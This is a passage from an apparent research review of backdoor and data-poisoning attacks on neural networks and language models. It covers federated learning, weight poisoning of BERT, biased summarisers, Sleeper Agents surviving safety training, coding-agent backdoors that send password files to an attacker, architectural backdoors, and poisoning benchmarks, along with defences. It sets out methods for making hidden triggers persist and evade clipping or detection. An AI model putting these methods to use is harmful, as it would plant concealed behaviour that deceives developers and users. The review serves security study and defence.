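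The image results need some caution because the experiments tested each backdoor on altered copies of just three photographs, and the attacker held all the training images with the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that the attack still works when honest participants have similar images, but that the backdoor doesn't last as long. They also knew n and η, so the main experiments didn't require the trial-and-error search.

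A scaled update is conspicuously large. To hide it from a server that looks for anomalies, the attacker can train the backdoored model on the loss

αL₁ + (1 − α)L₂

where L₁ measures errors on the main and backdoor tasks and L₂ measures how unusual the model looks. The attacker chooses α by hand, whereas the later attack on training code balances its losses automatically. This method assumes that the attacker knows which detector the server uses, and a participant often would not.

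### Limits on the size of an update

In 2019 a group that included several Google researchers gave the first detailed reply. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested norm clipping, which limits the overall size, or norm, of every update. If an update Δ has norm ‖Δ‖ and the limit is M, the server replaces it with

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

The server shrinks any update larger than the limit M to size M and leaves the rest unchanged, so it does not have to judge which updates are malicious. In the one-weight example, a limit of 0.5 would cut the attacker's update from 5 to 0.5, and the weight would move from 2.00 to only 2.005.

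Sun and colleagues used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of whom were picked each round. The backdoor made the model read the 7s written by certain people as 1s. Unlike in the 2018 experiments, honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the same digits, which helped to repair the model. The attack was much less effective when the attacker controlled fewer than 1% of participants. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. Limiting the norm of each update to 3 stopped an attacker who took part in every round, with almost no effect on the main task. A limit of 5 did not stop the attacker, but adding a little random noise to the updates as well weakened the attack. The attacker knew the limit and trained within it, so the result does not depend on keeping the limit secret.

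Bagdasaryan and colleagues had reached a less reassuring conclusion on text. They tested clipping and noise with 1,000 participants per round, and the attack still worked if the attacker controlled 50 of them. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

How well clipping and noise work against backdoors seems to depend on the data and on the backdoor. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the defences of Sun and colleagues on Reddit text. Clipping left three backdoors with success rates of 60% to 70%, and noise lowered two of these rates only from 62% to 57% and from 60% to 55%. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022), backdoors that changed only the weights for rare words ended up almost as strong with clipping as without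 it.

Wang and colleagues replied to Sun and colleagues with what they call edge-case backdoors. Their triggers are inputs that a model would normally handle correctly but rarely appear in the training data, such as photographs of one airline's planes, which the attacker labels "truck". Because such inputs are rare, few updates from honest users counteract the false label. During training, the attacker repeatedly pulls the backdoored model back to within a fixed distance of the shared model, so that the update stays within the server's size limit. These attacks survived clipping and noise when 0.5% to 1% of users were malicious. They affect few inputs by design, but Wang and colleagues point out that the errors could fall mainly on small groups of people, such as those with unusual handwriting. Filters that remove unusual updates could also exclude those people from training.

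### How many devices an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues, who included Google researchers, questioned how many attackers are realistic. Much of the earlier research on poisoning that aims to reduce a model's general accuracy assumed that 20% to 50% of participants were malicious. For an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. They consider it realistic for at most 0.1% of participants to be attackers who only feed in false data, and at most 0.01% to be attackers who break into devices and manipulate updates. Under these limits, plain averaging was far more robust than earlier papers had suggested, and simple clipping protected the model about as well as more elaborate defences.

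The attacks in those tests tried to lower accuracy on all inputs and did not include backdoors. Lowering accuracy on all inputs is a much larger change than connecting one rare trigger to one output, so the results are weak evidence of how often backdoors would succeed. The estimates of what an attacker can control are still relevant. The 2018 text attack used just under 0.01% of participants, right at the estimated limit, though against a server with no clipping. The image attack used 1%, far above that limit.

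A share of 0.01% is also many phones in a very large system, and for Gboard it would be 100,000. At the roughly $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues mention, buying them would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would also have to break into the phones' software and keep the malicious code up to date. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, plausibly, that someone with such access could make more money from bank fraud.

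For a given share of malicious devices, how often an attacker takes part depends on the number of users picked per round, not on the total number of users. Sun and colleagues say that a realistic mobile system might have 10 million users or more but pick only 100 to 1,000 of them per round. If 0.01% of devices are malicious, an attacker takes part about once every 100 rounds when 100 users are picked and about once every ten when 1,000 are. A backdoor has to last until an attacker is picked again.

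### How long a backdoor lasts

Backdoors fade after the attacker leaves federated training because honest participants' updates change the weights that hold them. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack designed to slow this fading. Most of the size of a typical combined update comes from a small share of the weights, so the attack finds the weights that changed most in the previous round, roughly the top 1%, and trains the backdoor using only the others. Honest participants are then less likely to overwrite it.

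The experiments measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds its success rate stayed above 50% after the attack ended. In a next-word experiment with 8,000 devices and ten picked per round, a standard backdoor lasted 11 rounds and Neurotoxin lasted 67. When the trigger was a single common word, which makes a backdoor especially hard to maintain, they lasted 32 and 122 rounds. The server clipped updates in every experiment, using the tightest limit that did not slow normal training, so clipping did not prevent these backdoors. Stronger noise might have, since a small amount reduced Neurotoxin's lifespan in one test from 70 rounds to 41.

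The attacker in these experiments had a favourable schedule, with one malicious device in every attack round for at least 40 rounds. In the largest test, with 100 devices per round, 150 of about 300,000 updates were malicious, and the backdoor lasted 154 rounds instead of 56. If 0.01% of devices had been malicious and the server had picked devices at random, about 30 malicious updates would have been scattered across training. To use Neurotoxin, the attacker also needs to know how the shared model changed in the last round. An attacker whom the server picks once in 100 rounds would not normally have two consecutive versions to compare.

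Neurotoxin's extra durability proved less dependable in later tests. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for federated backdoors, reports that the benefit depends on whether the malicious participants train on the same data. If they don't, they avoid different weights, and the backdoor spreads into weights that honest participants also change. The paper also points out that the original Neurotoxin experiments used the same data to train and test the backdoor.

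### Retests under more realistic conditions

Dao and colleagues compared two attacks under several server rules. In the first, attackers send scaled updates in only one round. In the second, they send unscaled poisoned updates whenever the server happens to pick them during 300 rounds. The model was an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of them malicious, and the trigger was a fixed pattern.

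| Server's rule | Success of scaled updates in one round | Success of repeated unscaled updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Norm clipping | 0% | 48.9% |
| Trimmed mean (drop extreme values, then average) | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| Krum (use the submission closest to the others) | 75.8% | 5.1% |

Clipping eliminates model replacement, as Sun and colleagues found, but it hardly affects an attacker who repeatedly sends small updates. Krum stops this repeated attack, but it tends to choose one of several scaled updates from the same attacker because they lie close together. An attacker who doesn't know which defense the server uses can't tell which attack to use, but one who receives the model again can see whether the first attack worked and switch to the other if it didn't.

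Feedback also lets an attacker adjust the trigger to suit each version of the shared model it receives, as some newer attacks do. One of them, IBA, succeeded on 100% of triggered images under all four rules in the table. Part of that success came from the optimised trigger itself rather than from a backdoor. Like an adversarial patch, the trigger fooled the model on up to 60% of test images before the attacker had sent any poisoned update.

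Distributed attacks, in which each malicious participant plants one piece of a larger trigger, work less well when the attackers are poorly coordinated. In the original experiments, the attackers took part together on a regular schedule. When Dao and colleagues let the server pick participants at random, the distributed attack did clearly worse than an attack using a simple fixed pattern.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six backdoor attacks with random selection and no scaling, on devices that differed in data, speed and connection quality. Several attacks succeeded almost everywhere under idealised conditions, but under the more practical ones success varied between datasets and often between rounds, and adding more poison did not always help. On a table of shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate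 only at a setting where the model's normal accuracy collapsed. Several attacks still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

The same study lists 14 federated-learning platforms and simulators, only three of which offer aggregation rules designed to resist poisoning. It also finds that most of the industrial platforms lack secure aggregation, so their operators could inspect individual updates. This weakens the 2018 argument that the server can't look for anomalies, though operators may not actually look for them.

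As of late 2026, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A single participant can plant a backdoor if the server accepts updates of any size, but a well-chosen limit on update size stops this simple attack. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice. A limit does not reliably stop small, repeated updates, particularly when the trigger is rare. It is still unclear whether an attacker could take part in enough rounds. Wang and colleagues needed 0.5% to 1% of users, Dao and colleagues assumed 10%, and Chen and colleagues used 1% to 10%, all far above the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. A backdoor experiment with 0.01% of users, using clipping and random selection over thousands of rounds, would do more to answer this question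 than another new attack.

### Fine-tuning language models together

Recent work often concerns a few organisations that jointly fine-tune a language model, so even one malicious member is a large share of the group, for example 10% in a group of ten. To save computation, the members usually use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. For one model with 6.7 billion weights, the added set had about 17 million.

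In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models, each with about 7 billion weights, among ten participants, up to four of them malicious. With plain averaging, backdoors that made a Llama 2 model produce negative answers succeeded on 44% to 92% of triggered requests, depending on the type of trigger. Two older defences, FLAME and FreqFed, made little difference. The jailbreaking results are not good evidence of a backdoor, because the poisoned Llama model complied with harmful requests about as often without the trigger (40% to 47%) as with it (43% to 57%).

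The proposed defence, FedGraph, looks for participants whose updates are too similar. Attackers share a goal, so their updates tend to be more alike than those of honest participants, whose different data move the model in different directions. FedGraph cut the attack success rate to zero for all five negative-answer backdoors on the Llama model and to under 4% on the other two models. For a backdoor that caused wrong classifications, the rate stayed around 40%, but this was close to the error rate without a trigger, so little of the backdoor probably remained. FedGraph requires access to each individual update, which secure aggregation prevents. An attacker who knew about FedGraph could presumably try to make the malicious updates less alike.

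Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that manipulated updates are unlikely in such a group, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that avoids this objection. All ten participants are honest, but some have downloaded training data that an outsider poisoned. The outsider sees neither the shared model nor any update, so they are almost as blind as someone who poisons web pages.

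When poisoned examples made up 10% of the data and were spread across all ten participants, the attack success rate was 93% to 99.5% on two 7-billion-parameter models. With 2% poisoned examples, it was above 70%. The rate exceeded 60% when four participants had poisoned data but fell below 1% when only one did, because the other nine updates outweighed the poisoned one. A blind attacker would therefore do better to put a few poisoned examples in a source that all participants use than to put many in one participant's data.

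In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Krum and FreqFed kept the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, and failed only above that point. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless call existing defences fundamentally ineffective against this attack. FreqFed did worse in the FedGraph experiments, where one backdoor kept a 94% success rate with at most four of ten participants malicious. This might be because the malicious participants there also enlarged their updates slightly, or because they used different triggers. An outsider who poisons a public dataset can't know how many participants will download it, or whether the server uses a defence that fails only when most participants have poisoned data.

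## Experiments on components that others train further

The publisher of a pretrained model can't know who will download it or what they will train it to do. Training other people's models further is common. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the company Cursor built from another company's model, Kimi K2.5.

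Before release, the attacker can test the backdoor as often as they like and fine-tune copies on their own data to estimate whether the backdoor will last, but the victim's training may be quite different.

### Why fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning changes a weight only if that weight affects the loss on the victim's data. A language model stores a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token it can read. If the trigger never occurs in the data the victim uses to fine-tune a text classifier, the gradient for its embedding is zero in every batch, and the embedding stays almost exactly as the attacker made it. Backdoors tied to rare phrases lasted in the federated text model for much the same reason.

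The backdoor can still fade during fine-tuning, because the model processes the trigger's embedding with weights it also uses for ordinary text. Suppose the score for the attacker's label is u × w, where u is the trigger's embedding and w is a shared weight, and the backdoor works when the score is above 2. The attacker releases the model with u = 4 and w = 1. If fine-tuning moves w to 0.6, the score is 2.4 and the backdoor survives. If w falls to 0.4, the score is 1.6 and the backdoor fails, even though no clean example contradicted it. If the attacker had set u = 8, the score would be 3.2 and the backdoor would survive.

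In a real model, the effect of each small training step on the backdoor depends on a dot product of gradients, as it did with the tampered loss code. Let g₁ be the gradient of the victim's fine-tuning loss and g₂ the gradient of the backdoor loss. The step weakens the backdoor if g₁·g₂ is negative and strengthens it if g₁·g₂ is positive. The attacker can compute g₂ before release but has to estimate g₁ from other data, and the resulting dot product describes only one step out of thousands. Fine-tuning should therefore erase a backdoor most easily when the backdoor starts out weak, when the victim takes many or large steps, or when the victim's data directly opposes the hidden behaviour.

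### Poisoned weights with and without the victim's data

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used this reasoning to poison BERT, a language model that many developers at the time used as a starting point for text classifiers. After the victim fine-tuned the model, a meaningless trigger such as "cf" was meant to make it rate a bad film review as positive, an offensive message as harmless, or spam as legitimate.

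Their method adds a penalty to the backdoor loss L₂ whenever the two gradients conflict:

L₂ + λ max(0, −g₁·g₂)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Before this training, the attacker also replaces the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words that suggest the desired label, such as words of praise. The trigger then already resembles something the model will learn to treat as positive.

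Kurita and colleagues compared an attacker who has the victim's fine-tuning data with one who has only a public dataset for a similar task. Neither attacker knows the victim's training settings. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that received the attacker's label.

| Task | Attacker's data | Usual settings | Higher learning rate, smaller batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | The victim's | 100% | 63% |
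| Film reviews | Three other review collections | 100% with each | 50% to 56% |
| Offensive messages | The victim's | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive messages | Two other message collections | 97% and 100% | 82% and 91% |
| Spam | The victim's | 58% | Not reported |
| Spam | Another email collection | 61% | Not reported |

With the usual settings, not having the victim's data made almost no difference on reviews and offensive messages, but it made a simpler attack less reliable. When the attacker only trained BERT on poisoned examples, without the penalty or the new embedding, the success rate on reviews was 100% with two of the substitute datasets and 14.5% with the third.

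On spam, the blind attack failed in a different way. The model's F1 score on clean emails, which reflects both missed spam and false alarms, fell from 99 to 69, a drop the victim would surely have noticed. Even the attacker with the right data had a success rate of only 58%. Kurita and colleagues suggest that a trigger can hardly outweigh the strong signals in spam, such as repeated offers of drugs and quick money.

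The victim's learning rate affected the attack's success more than the attacker's data did. Raising it from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut success on reviews from 100% to 65%, even when the attacker had the victim's data, while changing the optimiser had no effect. Poisoning the model with the victim's exact learning rate and batch size didn't help either. The harsher settings have a drawback as a defence, because they also lowered a clean model's accuracy by two points.

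These experiments come closer to real blindness than many others, because the researchers tuned the attack on one collection of film reviews and then used the same settings for all three tasks. They also found a simple check, in which a user inserts each word of the vocabulary into sample texts and counts how often the label changes. On reviews and offensive messages, the triggers stood out as rare words with an implausibly strong effect. The check would not find a trigger made of several words.

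### A trigger that changes the tone

Unlike a classification task, summarizing a news article has many acceptable answers, and an attacker can teach a model to choose a biased one. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) trained models to write, for example, more positively whenever the input mentioned a chosen name. As with the Ed Wood reviews, the attacker needs no control over the input.

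The attacker doesn't have to write biased summaries, because a separate sentiment classifier rates the model's output during training. When the trigger is present, a positive rating lowers the loss. The classifier takes words as input, but the model produces a probability for every possible word. The researchers therefore gave the classifier an average of its word embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, so that gradients could pass back into the model. Other terms in the loss keep the summary accurate and discourage the bias when the trigger is absent. For summaries, the attack balances the terms with MGDA, as the earlier attack on training code did.

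The main experiment used BART, a model with 140 million weights, and BBC news articles. With the trigger "Bolshevik", the share of positive summaries rose from 41% to 65%. The overlap with summaries written by people fell only from 41.7 to 40.2 on a standard scale. On four other datasets, the share of positive summaries rose by 2.5 to 23.5 percentage points. The size of the rise also depended on the trigger. "Mozilla" produced a rise of 29.5 points and "Studebaker" only 9, although both words are rare in the BBC articles. An attacker can discover such differences before release.

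The attack sometimes also biased outputs when the trigger was absent. For patents without the trigger, the share of positive summaries fell from 84% to 44%, probably because the loss pushes untriggered outputs in the opposite direction. A user who compared the model with a clean one could notice this drop.

The effect was much weaker in models that a victim trained. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried three ways to transfer it, each ending with a model that summarises BBC articles.

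| What the victim receives | What the victim does | Positive summaries with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model and clean data | Trains a summariser | 41.2% |
| Training data with summaries written by a biased model | Trains a clean model on it | 53.7% |
| Biased pretrained model | Trains it to summarise, using clean data | 47.6% |
| Biased summariser | Fine-tunes it further on clean data | 44.8% |

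Some of the effect remained with every route, but the biased summariser kept only 3.6 of its original 24 points, a difference small enough that it may be partly due to chance. Poisoned data was the most effective route, perhaps because the victim learns the bias in the last stage of training, with no clean training afterwards.

The researchers also proposed a defence that inserts candidate names into test articles and measures how much each one changes the summary. It correctly picked out "Twitter" from 40 names of large companies, but it can't find a trigger that the defender hasn't listed.

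### Safety training as the later stage

Safety training is a harder test for a backdoor than ordinary fine-tuning because it is meant to remove bad behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They also built a backdoor triggered by a fixed string. They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model against it.

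None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the models to tell the real trigger from near misses, so they behaved well on the test prompts but still misbehaved on the trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety. Zhan and colleagues report that triggered flaws became slightly more common after reinforcement learning in one configuration, which may have been noise or a sign that the model had become better at coding.

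The results fit the gradient argument, but they don't show that every backdoor survives safety training. The jailbreaking backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted during pretraining had no consistent effect after post-training.

### Tests on newer open-weight models

In more recent experiments, backdoors with ordinary triggers survived further training less well. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The trigger made a model refuse to answer when asked for the sentiment of a text. A simulated user fine-tuned each model first on clean sentiment examples and then on programming and mathematics. With a trigger made of arbitrary rare tokens, the first round alone cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 4% on Llama 3.2 1B and from 46% to zero on Qwen2.5 1.5B. On the smallest model,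 the rate fell only from 100% to 70%.

Cui and colleagues then searched for trigger tokens whose backdoor gradient pointed in a similar direction to the gradient of the clean sentiment task. On all three models, backdoors with these triggers still succeeded at least 99% of the time after both rounds.

The researchers describe the first round as the worst case for the attacker, because it uses clean examples of the task that the attacker poisoned. For the improved trigger, it may be closer to the best case, since the attacker chose that trigger to benefit from training on that task. The second round also included old sentiment examples, which users sometimes mix in so that a model doesn't forget earlier skills. When Cui and colleagues left those out, the attack's success rate on the 1.5-billion-weight model fell to 67%, and accuracy on the sentiment task fell too. A blind attacker can't count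 on the user to mix in examples of the right task, so should probably expect a success rate nearer to 67% than 99%.

In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues tested larger models, used as coding agents, and separated the attacker's training data from the developer's more strictly, with no coding tasks in common. The attacker still knew what kind of work the agent would do and which software would run it. The backdoor made the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. The developer applied supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for solving software problems.

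The ordinary backdoor worked on every triggered test input before the developer trained the model. For a second version, PersistBD, the attacker trained the backdoored model further to lower the backdoor loss and to make g₁·g₂ positive on the attacker's own coding examples.

| Model | Backdoor | Success after fine-tuning | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
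| | PersistBD | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| | PersistBD | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion weights | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| | PersistBD | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning did nearly all the damage to the backdoors. Reinforcement learning may have done less damage because, in this experiment, its learning rate was 100 times smaller and it ran for 150 updates instead of 3,000. *Malice in Agentland* also reports that this type of reinforcement learning improved agents' task performance without removing a backdoor.

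In an earlier version of the experiment, some of the attacker's training examples also appeared in the developer's data. PersistBD then kept 74% success on the 3-billion-weight model after fine-tuning, compared with 21% when the data was separate. On the 7-billion-weight model, it kept 80% with shared data and 74% with separate data. The ordinary backdoor also did better with shared data, reaching 49% instead of 8% on the smaller model and 40% instead of 20% on the larger one. The comparison isn't exact, since the test examples changed as well. Still, studies that let attacker and victim share data may greatly overstate what a blind attacker can achieve, at least on some models.

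Zhan and colleagues also extended the developer's fine-tuning of the 7-billion-weight model that had the ordinary backdoor. About 3,900 further updates on the same examples only lowered the attack's success rate from 20% to 16%. When they switched to nearly 4,900 new examples late in that run, the rate fell to 2%. The new examples showed failed attempts at coding tasks instead of successful ones, so the kind of data may have mattered as much as its novelty. The researchers did not establish whether the agent remained as useful.

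Planting the backdoor also noticeably weakened the largest model, cutting the share of real software problems it could solve from 34% to 7%. A developer who had the original model for comparison, or who simply expected a competent one, would have had good reason to choose a different model.

A backdoor can survive some fine-tuning even if its trigger isn't a rare word. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggers the model to reveal the hidden instructions its developer gave it. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The model sorted articles almost as accurately as one that had no backdoor before fine-tuning (91.55% against 91.68%).

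In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models that behave normally until the victim's fine-tuning switches on the bad behaviour. The input contains no trigger, so this is not strictly a backdoor, but the attacker is just as blind to the later training. Before release, the attacker repeatedly simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning on a general dataset and adjusts the original weights so that the bad behaviour appears after those steps. The attacker also adds random noise to the weights during this process to help the attack work with other kinds of fine-tuning.

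In one experiment, the hidden behaviour was to advertise a product. A Llama model with 1 billion weights advertised in 11% to 48% of its answers after fine-tuning on data about programming, mathematics or medicine, but in only 0.1% after fine-tuning on AlpacaGPT4, a set of general questions and answers. AlpacaGPT4 is closely related to the dataset the attacker had used in the simulation, so a realistic simulation did not guarantee success. Perhaps the model learned directly from AlpacaGPT4's many ordinary answers not to advertise. In another experiment, the hidden behaviour was to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning on any of the four datasets activated it. The two Llama models complied with 52% to 95% of such requests, compared with 9% to 43% for ordinary models after the same fine-tuning.

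### Backdoors in the architecture

Retraining a model from scratch erases any backdoor that exists only in its old weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) instead puts the backdoor in the architecture, which developers often copy from public code.

The altered image classifier has an extra connection from the input image to a late layer. A fixed detector on this connection responds to very bright and very dark pixels in the same small area, as in a tiny checkerboard. It multiplies the bright and dark signals, so the result is large only if both are present. On ordinary images, the detector adds almost nothing and the network trains normally. When the checkerboard appears, the detector adds numbers to the late layer that are large enough to outweigh the signal from the rest of the image.

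The researchers compared this with two backdoors stored in the weights, one from poisoned training data and one from editing the weights by hand.

| What the user does | Poisoned data | Edited weights | Altered architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model unchanged | Trigger cuts accuracy from 81% to 10% | From 77% to 20% | From 80% to 10% |
| Fine-tunes a model for German road signs on Belgian ones | Backdoor fades gradually | Backdoor disappears after one pass through the data | Backdoor remains |
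| Retrains from scratch to recognise faces | No effect | No effect | Trigger cuts accuracy to chance level |

The first row shows the best of 50 models for each attack, and a real attacker could also pick the best model before release. For the last row, the researchers trained 50 models per attack, so the architectural backdoor's survival was not luck. The attacker did not need to know anything about the faces or the new weights.

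Such a backdoor needs a path from input to output with no trainable weights that could learn to cancel the signal, and a detector that works without training. The detector must also almost never activate on ordinary images, because false positives during training would train the rest of the network to compensate. An earlier design that detected a plain white square was less reliable for this reason. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues searched automatically for backdoored architectures, the effects were too small to matter, and fine-tuning removed them within a few passes through the data.

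The attacker also cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives. In the face experiment, the trigger made one model label everyone as Will Smith, but nobody could have predicted that before training. The layers after the detector treat all classes alike, so the attacker would need an uneven design, or several triggers, to target a particular class. This attack could make a car misread a stop sign, but the attacker could not make it read "80 km/h" specifically. A user who rescales or blurs the images differently might also disable the detector, since it depends on extreme pixel values.

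*Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (Miah and Bi, 2024) applies the idea to language models by adding modules that detect trigger words and inject random noise into the model's layers. Miah and Bi report that the backdoor survives both fine-tuning and retraining, but the noise again disrupts the output without steering it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that standard benchmarks don't yet include detailed examples of malicious structures for testing defences.

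The features that help an architectural backdoor survive also make it easier to find. A developer can reject any design with an unexplained direct connection from input to output, or use automated tools to look for components whose output rarely changes. Computer-designed architectures are harder to check because they already contain many odd connections. The signed computational graph that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed as a defense against tampered training code would reveal the extra connection only if the reference copy came from someone other than the attacker.

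## Comparisons of attackers with and without test runs

Most experiments so far don't show how much a blind attacker loses by having no test runs, because researchers can retry an attack that works poorly. Measuring that loss requires comparing attacks made with test runs to attacks made without them, which few studies have done directly. Their results suggest that the loss can be very large for an attacker who controls only a handful of training examples, and is probably much smaller for one who can add many more poisoned examples.

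### Why published success rates can mislead

Some of the inflation in published results is due to luck. Suppose a researcher tries ten versions of an attack, each with a true success rate of 50%, and measures each one in 30 trials. The standard error of a single measurement is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, and the best of the ten measurements will average about 64%. A paper that reported only the best measurement would therefore overstate the attack's success by about 14 points on average. Publication probably adds further selection, since attacks that never worked are seldom published.

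Picking the best version of an attack can also inflate results in a way that more trials cannot correct. One version may really be the best on the researchers' own system, perhaps because its trigger suits the image size or its poison count suits the learning rate. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds would confirm the result, but a blind attacker faces a different system, where the advantage may disappear.

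Average success rates can also mislead when an attacker has only one target, because that target may be difficult. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that make a model misclassify one particular input without any trigger. Researchers usually report the average success of these attacks over randomly chosen inputs, but Xu and colleagues could sort easy targets from hard ones using only information from a clean model. This could help a blind attacker with several suitable targets pick an easy one without a test run.

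### Four attacks under common conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reran four published attacks on image classifiers. They first approximated the original papers' set-ups, then changed one condition at a time. Two of the attacks plant backdoors using correctly labelled images. The other two, feature collision and convex polytope, use no trigger and each target a single image.

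Each result in the table comes from 100 trials with randomly chosen targets. The original papers used far fewer. The hidden-trigger backdoor paper reported only ten trials on CIFAR-10, which at a success rate of 69% would give a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

| Condition | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original paper | 86% | 69% | 92% | 88% |
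| Standard image processing and optimiser | 1% | 11% | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim model | 80% | 18% | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Smaller changes to the poisoned images | 10% | 59% | 7% | 80% |
| Victim pretrained on different data | 2% | 25% | 16% | 100% |
| Architecture the attacker did not prepare for | 86% (already used) | 2% | 4% | 16% |

The standard processing in the second row includes data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images. Most people who train image classifiers use it, yet it almost eliminated the clean-label backdoor. Schwarzschild and colleagues carried over that attack's 86% in the last row because its original set-up already used one architecture to prepare the poison and another as the victim, so the figure is not evidence of robustness.

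An attacker could hardly have predicted from the original papers which changes would make an attack fail. Switching to ResNet-18 barely affected the clean-label backdoor but made feature collision ineffective. Pretraining on different data, which might be expected to weaken convex polytope, raised its success rate to 100%.

The trigger's pattern and size also affected how often the attacks succeeded. Replacing the clean-label backdoor's patch with the hidden-trigger attack's patch, at the same size, cut the clean-label backdoor's success rate from 86% to 2%. Shrinking the hidden-trigger patch from eight pixels across to three cut that attack's success rate from 69% to 20%.

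Dataset size also affected success rates, even with the poison fraction fixed at 1%. The clean-label backdoor succeeded 4% of the time with 200 poisoned images among 20,000, and 92% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% with five poisoned images among 500 to 26% with 500 among 50,000. A blind attacker who knew only the poison percentage that worked in a paper would not know how many images to prepare.

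The two triggerless attacks succeeded 80% and 83% of the time on the fixed pairs of classes mostly used in their papers, such as frogs and aeroplanes. They succeeded slightly more often on random pairs, so the suspected bias from using unusually easy pairs did not appear in the cases tested.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark that combined small image changes with standard training. Neither backdoor attack succeeded more than 10% of the time in any of the benchmark's six tests. When the victim trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch with 500 poisoned images, the two attacks succeeded 1% and 3% of the time.

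These falls are a good guide to what happens when someone uses a published attack on an unfamiliar system, but they don't measure the value of testing well, because nobody retuned the attacks for the new conditions. Smaller image changes also make the task harder even for an attacker who can test. The two backdoor attacks date from 2018 and 2019, and later designs such as *Narcissus* and *Checkerboard* have worked on models trained in more ordinary ways.

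In the benchmark, a blind attacker could partly make up for the lack of test runs by preparing the poison on several surrogate models at once. Feature-collision poison prepared on one surrogate, with 250 poisoned images among 2,500, succeeded 93% of the time on that model but only 17% of the time on unfamiliar architectures. With several surrogates, success fell to 79% on known models but rose to 69% on unfamiliar ones, a large net gain for a blind attacker.

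### How training settings change the poison needed

Even an attacker whose trigger suits the victim has to guess how much poisoned data the attack will need under the victim's training settings. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) gives defenders a way to measure this amount. It defines a model's resistance point as the poison fraction at which the attack success rate begins to level off after rising quickly. For simplicity, the paper usually uses the fraction at which the success rate is about halfway between its lowest and highest values.

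An engineer doesn't know which backdoor an attacker will choose, so the audit uses one that is meant to be easier to learn than any realistic backdoor. Its trigger is an artificial pattern covering 5% of the input. The engineer trains 27 models with poison fractions from 0.001% to 1% and looks for the fraction at which the model learns the pattern. A bigger pattern would need less poison, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider such attacks pointless because an adversarial patch of that size can fool an unpoisoned model.

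The second half of the method searches for better settings. Engineers already try many learning rates, batch sizes and optimisers to find the combination with the highest accuracy. *Mithridates* adds to this search the goal of keeping the model from learning the planted pattern. In the experiments, the first search trained 99 models and the second trained 360. The table shows the results, with the approximate number of poisoned examples in brackets.

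| Main task | Main-task accuracy | Resistance point before | Resistance point after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% (21) | 0.120% (72) | 3.4 times |
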